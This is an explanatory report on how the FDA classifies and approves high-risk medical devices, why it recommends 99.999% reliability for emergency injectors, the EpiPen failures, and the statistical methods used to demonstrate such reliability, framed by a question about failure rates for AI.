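# What FDA Reliability Standards for Medical Devices Imply for Acceptable AI Failure Rates

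## What must a maker show the FDA before selling a high-risk device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the US agency that decides whether companies may sell drugs, vaccines and many medical devices. Before a company can sell a high-risk device such as a pacemaker, the FDA must review the company's test data and approve the device. In an April 2020 draft, the agency also recommended that one group of products, injectors for life-threatening emergencies, deliver their drug successfully 99.999% of the time, which allows about one failure in 100,000 injections.

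Some people want a similar requirement for AI. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order for AI models that might create security vulnerabilities. Developers would release them only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order President Trump signed soon afterwards instead asked for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

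Whether we can use the FDA's reliability standards for life-saving products to set an acceptable failure rate for AI systems depends on what the FDA asks makers to show. For most high-risk devices, it does not ask for a failure rate.

### Device classes and routes to market

US law divides medical devices into three classes by how much control they need, as defined in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Classification Procedures*. A class I device, such as a tongue depressor, needs only "general controls", which are duties that apply to every maker, such as registering with the FDA and keeping records. A class II device also needs "special controls" for its type, such as performance standards or a patient registry. A device belongs in class III if the FDA lacks the information to conclude that general and special controls would be enough, and the device also sustains life, is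 substantially important for preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

Both halves of the class III definition affect how a device is classified. When information about a device is missing, the device goes into class I if the stakes are low, but into class III if it keeps someone alive. Classifying a device doesn't require anyone to measure how often it fails.

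A device's class largely determines its route to market. Most class II devices that need review go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and tested performance to one already legally on sale. PolicyRisk gives the infusion pump as an example. Most of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorized took this route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Under its guidance on inspections, the FDA does not ordinarily inspect the factory before clearing a 510(k) device.

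A new kind of device goes into class III by default, even if its risks are mild, because there is no existing device it can be equivalent to. Its maker can use the De Novo process to ask the FDA to place it in class I or II instead. The FDA responds with a written order, according to the Federal Register's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021).

The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations* (2019) gives a hypothetical example of a support that stops an implant from shifting. In a trial with over 200 patients, no implant moved during the first year. A handful of supports malfunctioned, but none caused serious harm. The FDA would probably put the device in class II, with special controls that include durability and corrosion tests. Makers of similar supports could then compare their devices to it in a 510(k).

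Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for class III devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves. It is the most demanding of the three routes and the closest to what people usually mean by "FDA-style approval".

### The premarket approval process

According to the FDA's *PMA Review Process*, a maker may request a "determination" meeting early in development, at which the agency decides what type of scientific evidence it will need to judge the device's effectiveness. The FDA puts its decision in writing within 30 days and must keep to it unless doing so would be contrary to public health.

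The maker then applies for approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Premarket Approval of Medical Devices*, the application must explain how the device works, how and where the company makes it, and what treatments or tests patients could use instead. The engineering evidence includes laboratory results on stress, wear and shelf life. The clinical evidence covers the trial protocols, results, complications, and any device failures and replacements. The maker must also supply a copy of the individual report form for each subject who died or did not complete the trial.

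The application must also include any other information about the device's safety and effectiveness that the maker knows of or reasonably should know of, including published reports, "whether adverse or supportive". An omission that would mislead a reasonable person can count as a false statement, and the FDA can refuse an application that contains a false statement of material fact.

A clinical trial usually follows patients for only one or a few years. In the laboratory, engineers can test an implant under worst-case conditions, simulate many years of use and keep going until it breaks. The FDA guidance on benefit and risk describes such tests as the most robust long-term evidence for some implants, and the results can significantly influence the agency's decision independently of the clinical findings.

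FDA staff first check whether the application is complete. According to Headlee's *Introduction to the Premarket Approval Application (PMA) Program*, a set of FDA training slides, they have 15 days for an administrative check and 45 days from receipt to decide whether to file the application, which means accepting it as complete enough for full review. Under the regulation, the FDA then has 180 days from filing to review the application, and major new data can extend that period by up to 180 days.

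A team that includes clinicians, statisticians and engineers does the substantive review. By day 90, the team either keeps working with the company or sends a major deficiency letter, which puts the application on hold until the company has answered every point.

Meanwhile, the FDA checks whether it can trust the application. Inspectors may visit the factory to see whether the company follows manufacturing quality rules, and auditors examine the clinical study data.

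If a device is the first of its kind, the FDA generally takes it to an advisory panel of outside experts, which can include clinicians, academics, statisticians and patients. The panel meets in public and makes a recommendation, which the FDA considers but does not have to follow. Once the FDA understands a type of device well enough, it stops sending routine applications for that type to the panel.

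The review ends in one of four ways:

- An approval order lets the maker sell the device.
- An approvable letter means that the FDA expects to approve the device once the maker supplies specific information or accepts specific conditions.
- A "not approvable" letter lists deficiencies, which may take new studies to fix.
- A denial order refuses approval.

When it approves a device, the FDA also publishes a summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind its decision.

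Under the eCFR's *Postapproval Requirements*, the FDA can attach conditions to its approval, such as restrictions on who can sell or use the device, batch testing, or continuing evaluation of the device's "safety, effectiveness, and reliability". If the maker fails to meet a condition, the FDA has grounds to withdraw approval.

After approval, the maker must file a PMA supplement for any change that affects the device's safety or effectiveness, and the FDA normally has to approve it before the change is made. A new component, factory or packaging can require a supplement. However, the maker can strengthen a warning once the FDA has acknowledged the supplement, and a change that follows a plan the agency approved in advance needs no supplement.

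Once the device is on the market, the company must report deaths and serious injuries that the device caused or may have contributed to, and file an annual report, according to the FDA's *PMA Postapproval Requirements*. If device failures force a change in the design, manufacture or labeling, the company must submit another supplement. The FDA can also order a surveillance study at any time for certain devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

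### Reasonable assurance and valid scientific evidence

The maker must use all of this evidence to meet one legal test, which is "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Section 860.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines that assurance separately for safety and for effectiveness.

- **Safety:** the probable benefits to health outweigh the probable risks when people use the device as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show the absence of "unreasonable risk of illness or injury".
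- **Effectiveness:** the device will provide "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the people it is for.

Neither definition has a number in it. "Significant portion" could mean most patients or a minority, depending on the device.

The FDA may rely only on "valid scientific evidence" in reaching its conclusion. That includes well-controlled studies, partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories from qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale. Isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions don't qualify, though the FDA may use them to identify a device of questionable safety.

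Evidence of effectiveness must meet a higher standard and should come mainly from well-controlled investigations. These compare the device with no treatment, a placebo, an established treatment, or the past record of similar patients. The tested device must also be standardized in its design and performance, or the results might not describe the product that patients later receive. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may accept other valid evidence if it is sufficient to show effectiveness.

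Section 860.7 also lists factors that the FDA must consider: who will use the device, the conditions of use, the benefit weighed against the harm, and "the reliability of the device". The entry on reliability is only that phrase, with no target, definition or test method.

### Weighing benefit against risk

Because there is no fixed limit, reviewers have to weigh each device's risks against its benefits. The FDA's 2019 guidance includes hypothetical cases, two of which show how much the acceptable rate can vary.

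One example is an implant that replaces a dementia patient's failing memory. The surgery alone carries an 8% risk of serious adverse events, and the device adds other risks, including partial paralysis. The FDA says it would probably still approve the implant, with a label that prominently states the 8% risk and a restriction to highly trained physicians. Patients in the early stages of dementia benefit a lot, they have no alternative treatment, and many have said they would accept the risk.

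The other is a blood test for women whose mammogram looks suspicious enough that doctors would normally recommend a biopsy. A negative result would let a woman wait a few months instead. In a study of 400 women, 228 tested negative, and three of them (1.3%) turned out to have cancer. The maker argues that this rate is acceptable because doctors usually tell women with a less suspicious type of mammogram to wait, even though about 2% of those women have cancer.

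The FDA says it might refuse this test. The maker beat a benchmark that seems sensible, but a missed cancer may not do the same harm in both groups of women. The maker also has not shown how to weigh avoided biopsies against missed cancers. The study found 225 women who could have safely skipped an immediate biopsy and three whose cancers the test missed, but that 75-to-one ratio does not establish whether 75 avoided biopsies are worth one delayed cancer diagnosis.

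In its hypothetical examples, the FDA leans towards approving a device with an 8% rate of one harm and towards refusing a device with a 1.3% rate of another. The agency warns that these examples don't predict real decisions, but they show that reviewers don't hold every device to the same maximum rate of harm.

The guidance also summarizes real decisions that follow the same pattern. The FDA rejected a permanent birth control implant that worked well over two years and had few adverse events. The implant had fractured in a few women, which no bench or animal test had predicted, and safe and effective alternatives were available. But the agency approved a device for a rare and rapidly fatal cancer, even though it worked no better than standard treatment, because its side effects were less severe.

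Much of this depends on risk tolerance, meaning how much risk a person, a company or a society will accept for a given benefit. The FDA gives considerable weight to patients' own tolerance. In the guidance, an "unreasonable risk" is one that no set of reasonable patients would endure for the probable benefit. The agency may also accept more uncertainty about a novel device when patients have few alternatives. As better treatments arrive, a risk that was acceptable for the first device of its kind may be too high for later ones.

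### Reliability, demands and failure rates

Reliability is narrower than safety. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020) defines it as the probability that an injector will perform as intended, without failure, for a given time under specified conditions.

A failure rate means little without its unit. Suppose nurses use 1,000 single-use injectors, and two fail to deliver the drug. Each attempted injection is a *demand*, an occasion on which the product must work. The *failure rate* is two per 1,000 demands, and the observed reliability is 99.8%. A pacemaker works around the clock, so it makes more sense to count its failures per year.

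Whether two failures in 1,000 is acceptable depends on the alternatives. A patient with a severe allergic reaction and no other treatment within reach would gladly accept that risk, but a hospital would reject the injector if it could buy a more reliable one at the same price.

A failure is also different from a harm. If a nurse has a second injector at hand, the first one can fail without hurting anybody. And a device can harm a patient while working as designed, as many implants do through the surgery needed to put them in. In its benefit-risk guidance, the FDA uses "rates" to mean harmful events per patient or per unit of time, whereas the injector figure counts failed injections.

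### The legal force of the injector figure

The approval rules contain no general failure rate. The 99.999% figure comes from a document with much less legal force.

The highest authority here is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a statute that only Congress can change. The FDA fills in the details through regulations, such as section 860.7. According to the FDA's *PMA Regulations*, the agency makes a regulation by publishing a proposed rule, asking for comments, evaluating them and then publishing a final rule. Companies must obey both statutes and regulations.

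The FDA uses final guidance documents to explain its current thinking, but they don't bind the agency or the public. In these documents, "should" marks a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute and the regulations. A draft guidance carries even less weight, because the FDA circulates it for comment before settling on a final version. The injector document is a draft, and its pages are marked "Not for Implementation".

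A company that proposes a different reliability figure therefore doesn't break the law, but it would still have to persuade the FDA's reviewers that its injector meets the binding rules. The draft describes what those reviewers have found acceptable so far.

The injector figure didn't come from the premarket approval (PMA) process, either. An emergency injector sold with its drug is a *combination product*, which joins a device with a drug or a biologic (a medicine such as a vaccine or an antibody). The FDA assigns a combination product to one of its centers according to the "primary mode of action", roughly the part that provides most of the treatment. In an adrenaline injector for allergic reactions, that part is the adrenaline. The FDA therefore reviews such injectors through its drug or biologics center, and the maker files a drug or biologics application instead of a PMA.

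The injector is still legally a device, though, so its maker must follow device rules on design as well as drug rules on manufacturing. The design rules require a product's specifications to address "the needs of the user and patient". The FDA interprets that phrase strictly for emergency injectors. The person using one may be a patient or a relative with no medical training and may have only one chance to use it, and nobody can test a single-use injector before the emergency.

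## What reliability does the FDA ask of emergency-use injectors, and why that figure?

In its April 2020 draft guidance, the FDA bases its 99.999% reliability figure on "the needs of the user and patient" and recommends that manufacturers show with 95% confidence that their injectors meet it.

The draft covers pen injectors, autoinjectors (spring-loaded devices that complete the injection once someone triggers them) and injectors worn on the body. These devices treat emergencies such as anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), opioid overdose, poisoning and very low blood sugar. The FDA says the draft's methods would also be useful for other emergency products, such as nasal sprays.

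An injector fails if its needle doesn't deploy, or if it doesn't finish delivering the drug when and as intended. One that goes off before it is needed can also count as a failure. The FDA generally wants makers to include dose accuracy, needle length, injection time and the force needed to trigger the device among their criteria. With a loose enough pass mark, a maker could reach 99.999% by counting half a dose as a success, so makers should base each pass mark on what matters clinically, not on what the factory can achieve or what makes the target easier to meet.

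The injector also has to meet the figure on its expiry date, after the shipping, drops and extreme temperatures it is likely to go through.

The 95% is the test's confidence level. If an injector's true failure rate were exactly one in 100,000, the test would reject it 95 times in 100. A maker that wants to pass therefore needs an injector with a failure rate clearly below one in 100,000.

### The difference between 99.999% and 99.99%

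Reliability of 99.99% means one failure in 10,000, ten times the rate at 99.999%. The FDA calls events at the higher rate "probable". In its experience, emergency injectors that fail this often are likely to have unacceptable rates of adverse events, and may be recalled.

*Understanding Your Process Reliability* (Motruk and Blazei, 2021), an article for a drug-delivery trade magazine, reports that in most applications the FDA wants 99.999% reliability for the injector as a whole but accepts 99.99% for each "essential performance requirement." The article lists four of these requirements: the force that triggers the device, how far the needle extends, how much drug comes out and how long that takes.

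An injector that only just met each of the four requirements would fall far short of the reliability the FDA recommends for the whole device. If it failed each requirement once in 10,000 injections, and never failed two in the same injection, one injection in 2,500 would go wrong. That is 40 times the failure rate the FDA's recommendation allows, which is one in 100,000.

Both figures are stricter than makers' earlier targets. According to Motruk and Blazei, most design tests historically targeted 99.9%, partly because a maker can check for one failure in 1,000 by firing a batch of injectors and counting how many work.

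### Why the FDA chose one in 100,000

A patient may get only one try and could die if the injector fails, so the FDA wants the reliability specification to reflect the severity of that outcome. This is a reason to make the failure rate as low as possible, but it doesn't determine a specific number.

The FDA arrives at one failure in 100,000 by comparing three rates. It considers one in 10,000 too frequent because of the harm and recalls it associates with that rate. It would like failures to be rarer than one in 1,000,000, but believes that requiring this with current technology could delay products or cause drug shortages. The FDA says its review of recent marketing applications shows that manufacturers can achieve one in 100,000.

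The worry about shortages makes sense. Suppose 100,000 people need an emergency injection. Improving the injector from one failure in 10,000 to one in 100,000 prevents nine failed injections. Improving it again, to one in 1,000,000, prevents about one more. If the second improvement made injectors so scarce or expensive that even two of the 100,000 people had none, more people would go without the drug than before.

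The same problem can arise at one in 100,000. Motruk and Blazei write that the FDA also applied the figure to some injectors already on sale, whose designers hadn't planned for it. Some makers had to rework their injectors, and critical treatments ran short in the meantime. Others had to buy more precise components or change their inspections, which raised costs. Motruk and Blazei don't estimate how many patients went without an injector, so we can't tell from their account whether the stricter figure did more good than harm in those years.

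The FDA explains what is wrong with one in 10,000 and with one in 1,000,000, but not why it would turn down one in 50,000. It also doesn't estimate how many people would die at each rate. Its choice is based mostly on feasibility. The FDA wants injectors to be "as safe and reliable as possible", and one in 100,000 is about the best it thought makers could manage without disrupting supply. If makers had only been able to reach one in 50,000, the FDA might have chosen that figure for the same reason.

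### The probability bands in ISO 14971

The FDA takes the words "probable", "remote" and "improbable" from ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on managing the risks of medical devices. Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009) reproduces the 2007 edition that the FDA cites. An annex to that edition divides probabilities into five bands, and the FDA discusses three of them.

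| Band in ISO 14971:2007 | Range | The FDA's view for emergency injectors |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 1,000 or more often | None given |
| Probable | From 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 | Likely to mean unacceptable harm, and perhaps recalls |
| Occasional | From 1 in 100,000 to just under 1 in 10,000 | None given |
| Remote | From 1 in 1,000,000 to just under 1 in 100,000 | An appropriate target |
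| Improbable | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Could cause shortages or delays |

The FDA skips the "occasional" band, which would include a rate of one in 50,000. Strictly, a rate of exactly one in 100,000 is also "occasional", though the FDA describes it as "remote". This hardly matters, because a failure rate only slightly better than the target counts as remote.

More importantly, ISO presents the bands as "examples of probability range", not as limits. A maker can define them differently for X-ray machines than for sterile dressings, and can choose the unit, such as harm per use, per device or per hour. The standard also leaves the maker to decide what risk is acceptable. ISO (2020) printed the same example bands in its guidance to the standard's 2019 edition, which sets no acceptable level of risk either. The FDA could use the bands, but it had to judge for itself that "remote" is good enough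 for an injector.

ISO's bands also describe the probability of *harm*, whereas the FDA counts failed injections. ISO's 2020 guidance converts one to the other by multiplying the probability of a hazardous situation by the probability that it leads to harm. Suppose one failed injection in ten led to a death, because the other nine patients had a second injector or reached a hospital in time. An injector that failed once in 100,000 uses would then lead to one death in 1,000,000 uses. When a maker can't estimate one of the two probabilities, ISO suggests setting it to 1 as a precaution. The FDA in effect does the same by treating each failed injection as though it were a harm.

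Some risks don't fit into such bands. ISO says makers can often estimate the probability of random faults, such as corrosion or wear. It considers this difficult for systematic faults, which are mistakes in a design, manual or program that stay hidden until a particular combination of circumstances triggers them. It gives software failure and sabotage as examples of risks whose probability is hard to know. If a maker can't estimate the probability of a harm, ISO tells it to judge the risk by severity alone.

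### The EpiPen failures

Motruk and Blazei trace the FDA's stricter expectations to well-publicized recalls of autoinjectors, such as the 2017 recall of the EpiPen, which delivers adrenaline. Mylan sold the EpiPen, and Pfizer's Meridian Medical Technologies unit made it, according to Fox Business' *FDA Warns Pfizer's Meridian Unit on EpiPen Oversight, Quality Issues*.

FDA investigators inspected Meridian's factory in Missouri in February and March 2017. The FDA's warning letter of September 5, *Meridian Medical Technologies, Inc. a Pfizer Company* (2017), describes what they found.

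In February 2016, Meridian tested a delivery of Power Paks, the component that makes an EpiPen deliver its dose, and one failed to fire. Meridian rejected that lot and one related lot and told its supplier to investigate, but kept building EpiPens with other lots. In April, a customer complained about an EpiPen that hadn't activated. Meridian took the injector apart and found the same type of defect, a deformed part inside the Power Pak. In June it concluded that the defect was infrequent and that it would take "no market action".

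Between 2014 and 2017, Meridian received 171 EpiPens that had failed to activate even though the patient had followed the proper steps. The factory's quality lead told investigators that the company had to take an injector apart to detect the defect. But Meridian left the vast majority of the 171 intact because its policy required management's approval to open one.

Meridian's records also showed hundreds of complaints about EpiPens that failed in life-threatening emergencies, and some of the patients later died. The letter doesn't give the number of deaths or establish that a working injector would have prevented them.

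Some EpiPens had released their adrenaline before anyone tried to use them. Meridian gave complaints about this its lowest priority, even though an empty injector helps a patient no more than one that won't fire.

Mylan attributed the recall to two reports from outside the United States of EpiPens failing to activate, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA warns Pfizer's Meridian over EpiPen flaws*. Meridian recalled all 13 US lots that might contain the deformed part, but only after the inspection had ended and the FDA had raised the matter several times. When the FDA announced the warning letter, it said it was not aware of defective EpiPens still on the market.

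None of this gives a failure rate for the EpiPen, because nobody counted how often people tried to use one. At one failure in 100,000, it would take about 17 million attempted injections to produce 171 failures. Sales figures wouldn't give the rate either, since many injectors expire unused, and some people whose injector fails may never report it. The FDA describes its target as equivalent to detecting one failure per 100,000 attempts after an injector goes on sale. The FDA could not have used records like Meridian's to check whether the EpiPen met that target.

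The investigators also found weaknesses in how Meridian had tested the EpiPen before selling it. Meridian's representatives said the company had never run validation tests, which check that a finished product does what its users need, and it hadn't updated its risk analysis since 2009. Its sampling plan would pass a design with an acceptable level of defects, but might also pass a worse one. In its draft guidance, the FDA addresses this sampling problem by asking for 95% confidence, so that a test will rarely pass an injector that falls short of the reliability target.

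### Malfunctions in clinical studies

Some studies of injectors in general did count the attempts. Dostal, Taubel and colleagues (2023), in *The Reliability of Auto-Injectors in Clinical Use*, pooled ten studies and found 12 malfunctions in 2,964 injections. That is 0.40%, or one in 247, about 400 times the rate in the FDA's draft. If all these injectors had met the FDA's figure, the chance of seeing even one malfunction would have been only about 3%.

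Nearly all the injections behind the one-in-247 figure came from devices for long-term conditions such as asthma, lupus and arthritis, which are outside the scope of the FDA's draft, so it can't be taken as the failure rate for emergency injectors. A patient whose weekly injection fails can usually get another one. Only one of the ten studies looked at adrenaline injectors, and it used training models. Its 48 participants each acted out an anaphylaxis emergency with an EpiPen and a TwinJect, another adrenaline injector. There was one malfunction in the 96 attempts, when a safety cap came off too early along with the outer case.

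The count of 12 is also uncertain. In seven cases the researchers either didn't find the cause or didn't report it, so a few of these may have been user errors rather than malfunctions. The review suggests that autoinjectors ordinarily fall far short of 99.999% reliability, but a few thousand injections provide little evidence about a device that is supposed to fail only once in 100,000 uses.

### User error

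The FDA's figure excludes user mistakes, though a working injector doesn't help a patient who presses the wrong end against their leg or pulls it away too soon. In a footnote to the draft, the agency limits the reliability data to the device's own performance and refers makers to separate guidance on human factors, the study of how people use and misuse products.

The reliability analysis does account for users where they affect the mechanism. The FDA asks makers to consider whether the needle will go through clothing, whether someone weakened by illness can work the device, and what might happen to it on a bus or in a harsh climate. But a failed injection doesn't count against the 99.999% if the injector would have worked for someone using it correctly.

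Dostal and colleagues also left out user error. The studies they reviewed contained no data on it, and the participants had received standard training. A parent using an injector for the first time on a child who can't breathe may have had no training.

The figure leaves out user error, so it could mislead as a guide to how often patients get their drug. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 100 makes a mistake that stops the injection. In 100,000 emergencies, about 1,000 patients would miss their dose because of a mistake and one because of a faulty injector, so injector and user together would be about 99% reliable. An injector that failed only once in 1,000,000 uses would prevent at most one of those missed doses, while halving the mistakes would prevent about 500.

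Makers can reduce mistakes through design or instructions, and ISO's 2020 guidance ranks instructions as less effective. Its examples of "information for safety", the lowest-ranked kind of protection, include the advice to press an adrenaline injector against the middle of the outer thigh and hold a young child's leg still.

The 99.999% target for the mechanism is fixed, but the FDA assesses user error in generic injectors, which are copies of a brand-name product, by comparison with the original. According to *Industry Perspective* (2025), a set of slides from the drug-delivery company Kindeva, the generic's maker compares the two products' labels, the steps a user must follow and the physical devices. If the differences might matter, the maker can change its design or run a study that measures how often people make errors.

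### Exceptions and the status of the draft

The FDA accepts that 99.999% reliability won't suit every emergency injector. A maker may propose another specification because of the product's design, the drug, the conditions of use, an urgent unmet medical need or counter-terrorism. The FDA encourages makers to discuss this with it during development, and to bring supporting data and an account of the risks, the benefits and any shortage. For example, a nerve agent antidote whose injector failed once in 20,000 times might still be worth stockpiling if there were no other antidote.

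The FDA announced the draft on April 22, 2020 and asked for comments by June 22. Pluta and Poska (2020) responded with *A Letter to the FDA on Technical Considerations For Demonstrating Reliability*, written on behalf of editorial board members of two journals on validation and manufacturing practice. They agreed that the FDA should clarify what it expects of emergency products and called the draft's information valuable.

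Six years later, in March 2026, the FDA's website still listed the document as a draft. The *OCMO Guidance Agenda*, a list of planned documents from the agency's Office of the Chief Medical Officer, lists it among the guidances the office hopes to publish later, as resources permit, rather than among the priorities for 2026. The office doesn't commit to issuing everything on the list.

Motruk and Blazei report that the FDA has nonetheless asked some makers to demonstrate this figure for both new and old injectors. Kindeva's slides from July 2025 still present 99.999% reliability with 95% confidence as the FDA's recommendation.

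In November 2025, ISO published its own document on the subject, *Specification and demonstration of system reliability of single-use drug delivery systems*, which tells manufacturers how to set a required level of reliability according to risk and how to show that a product meets it. According to BSI, the British standards body, it applies to disposable products that have one chance to deliver a single dose, whether or not the dose is for an emergency. A June 2025 draft had five reliability levels, with one set of requirements for demonstrating levels 1 to 3 and another for levels 4 and 5. Like the FDA, ISO counts only device failures and leaves user errors to a separate process.

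## How does a maker demonstrate one failure in 100,000?

To show that an injector fails less than once in 100,000 uses, makers test a sample, measure how close each injector comes to failing, and calculate the failure rate from those measurements. This takes far fewer injectors than counting failures, which would require firing about 300,000 without a single failure to reach 95% confidence. Each injector works only once, so that test would use up all of them.

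### Counting failures

Let R be the injector's reliability, the probability that any one injection works. If each injection succeeds or fails independently of the others, the probability that n injections all work is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. For 95% confidence, an injector that only just reaches the required reliability should have a 5% chance of passing. The maker therefore sets Rⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

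n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) gives the same formula for any confidence level, along with a longer one for tests that allow a failure. At 95% confidence, they give these sample sizes:

| Required reliability | Injections needed, no failures allowed | Injections needed, one failure allowed |
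|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 47,437 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | 474,385 |

Each extra nine of reliability multiplies the required sample by about ten. Testing a few thousand injections is feasible, but Motruk and Blazei call pass/fail testing "entirely impractical" for 99.99% or 99.999%. A maker may also have to repeat the test on different groups. If it tests both new and aged injectors, the FDA wants enough of each to give adequate results, so a zero-failure test of both would take about 600,000 injectors.

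### What 95% confidence means

The confidence level describes the test, and means that an injector less reliable than the target has less than a 5% chance of passing it.

When an injector passes a test with 95% confidence, the probability that it meets the target still depends on how good the designs were to begin with, which the test doesn't measure. Suppose makers test 1,000 designs, of which 900 just miss the target and 100 are excellent, failing once in 2.8 million uses. About 45 of the 900 would pass by luck, along with about 90 of the excellent ones. One in three of the designs that pass would then fall short of the target, rather than the one in 20 that a 95% probability would imply.

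Good injectors can also fail the test. An injector that fails once in 1,000,000 uses is ten times better than the target but still has a 26% chance of failing the test. To have a 90% chance of passing, an injector needs a true failure rate of about one in 2.8 million.

Statisticians call the chance of accepting a bad product the "consumer risk" and the chance of rejecting a good one the "producer risk". Allowing one failure in the test reduces the producer risk. An injector that fails about once in 890,000 uses would then pass nine times in ten, but the maker has to fire 474,385 injectors instead of the 299,572 needed when no failures are allowed.

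A maker can also reduce testing by using what it already knows. *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, gives an example in which testers measure use in miles and allow one failure. With a 10% consumer risk, the ordinary plan takes 7,780 miles and has a 58% producer risk. A plan that also uses earlier information takes 2,940 miles and has a 5% producer risk. This works only if the earlier information is relevant and correct.

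*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the underlying problem as a paradox, because the more reliable a product is, the fewer failures it produces, and engineers need those failures to prove its reliability. The usual solutions involve extra assumptions and more complicated models.

### Fault trees

Injector makers usually start with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. The failure to inject goes at the top. The ways this could happen, such as a needle that doesn't extend, go below it, and the causes of each go below those. The branches end in "basic events", which engineers can't usefully break down. The FDA wants the maker to provide evidence for the probability of each basic event and to link each one to a control in the design or the factory.

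Here is a very small fault tree with invented numbers. A real one would have many more branches.

| Part | What goes wrong | Failures per million injections |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | It won't come off | 1 |
| Spring | It doesn't drive the mechanism | 2 |
| Needle | It bends or stops short | 3 |
| Drug path | Something blocks the flow | 2 |
| Whole injector | Any of the above | 8 |

Any one of these faults ruins the injection, so all four parts have to work. If the faults are independent, the injector's reliability is the product of the four reliabilities:

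0.999999 × 0.999998 × 0.999997 × 0.999998 ≈ 0.999992

When the failure probabilities are this small, adding them gives almost exactly the same answer. Eight failures per million is one in 125,000, which is slightly better than the target of one in 100,000.

Motruk and Blazei point out that factories often inspect parts automatically, so a defective part reaches a patient only if the inspection misses it. If 200 springs in a million are defective and the inspection misses 1% of those, two per million get through, which is the spring failure rate in the table. To use such a figure, the maker may have to study how often its inspection system accepts defective parts.

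Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the events are independent. Suppose heat in the factory weakens the springs and puts the inspection camera out of focus, so that the camera misses half the defective springs. The springs would then cause 100 failures per million instead of two, and the injector would fail about once in 9,400 uses. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The FDA asks makers to look for such failures and to check whether the data support treating events as independent.

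Dependence between failures matters less across the four main branches. If a single blow both jams the cap and bends the needle, the patient still misses only one injection, so adding the two probabilities slightly overstates the risk. Dependence matters most where one thing is supposed to catch the failure of another.

A fault tree also leaves out any cause that nobody thought of. The FDA raised this problem with Zimhi, a prefilled syringe of naloxone, the opioid overdose treatment. According to Global Key Solutions' *FDA CRL*, which summarizes the agency's letter to the company, Adamis, the fault tree did not adequately demonstrate 99.999% reliability because it didn't cover all the basic design and manufacturing failure modes. The FDA at first refused to approve Zimhi, partly for this reason and partly because users might prick themselves with the needle. It later approved the product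 but required further studies of the device's reliability and of needlestick injuries after approval, according to the FDA's *Cross Discipline Team Leader and Division Summary Review*.

### Tolerance intervals

The fault tree needs a probability for each basic event, and a maker can't easily establish a rate of two in a million by counting failures either. If the maker fires 60 injectors and they all work, it has shown only 95.1% reliability with 95% confidence. But if it also measures the force needed to trigger each injector, it learns how close each one came to failing.

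Suppose a patient must be able to trigger the injector with at most 30 newtons of force, roughly the weight of three kilograms. The maker tests 60 injectors and finds that triggering them takes 20 newtons on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary) of 1.8 newtons.

If the forces follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 99.999% of them lie below a point 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. But the maker has estimated the mean and standard deviation from a sample of 60 injectors, which might happen to be more alike than the rest. It therefore needs a larger margin, of *k* standard deviations, where *k* depends on the sample size, the required reliability and the confidence level.

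Young (2017), in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*, gives the exact formula for a single limit:

k = t ÷ √n

Here n is the sample size and t is the 95th percentile of a noncentral t distribution, which is related to the bell curve but allows for error in both estimates. The distribution has n − 1 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality parameter of √n × 4.26. For 60 injectors, k is about 5.07.

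The maker then calculates:

20 + (5.07 × 1.8) ≈ 29.1 newtons

This is below the limit of 30 newtons, so the injector passes. With a standard deviation of 2.2 newtons, the result would have been 31.2 and the injector would have failed, even though probably none of the 60 tested would have needed more than about 26 newtons.

The range below 29.1 newtons is a *tolerance interval*, which covers at least a stated share of all units with a stated confidence. Two samples will rarely give the same interval, as Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Tolerance Intervals (Normal Distribution)* explains. If the maker took many samples of 60 and calculated an interval from each at 95% confidence, about 95% of the intervals would cover at least the required share of injectors.

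Testing more injectors lowers k only modestly, from about 5.5 with 30 injectors to about 4.6 with 300. A maker whose injector does not meet the requirement will often gain more by making its parts more uniform than by testing more injectors.

Trigger force can't be allotted the whole allowance of one failure in 100,000, because an injector can fail in other ways too. If four branches of the fault tree each get a quarter of the allowance, the k required for each rises to about 5.4. The injector in the example would still pass, since its limit is 5.56 standard deviations from the mean.

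Some quantities have both a lower and an upper limit. Motruk and Blazei give the example of a needle that should extend between 17.0 and 20.0 mm. The maker measures a sample and calculates that, with 95% confidence, at least 99.99% of needles extend between 17.6 and 19.4 mm. That range fits inside the limits, so the needle length passes.

A dimension may also depend on several parts. Each part could be within its own limits, but if they are all off in the same direction, the needle could still come out too short. The FDA therefore wants makers to analyze the parts separately and also together, in what engineers call a stack-up analysis.

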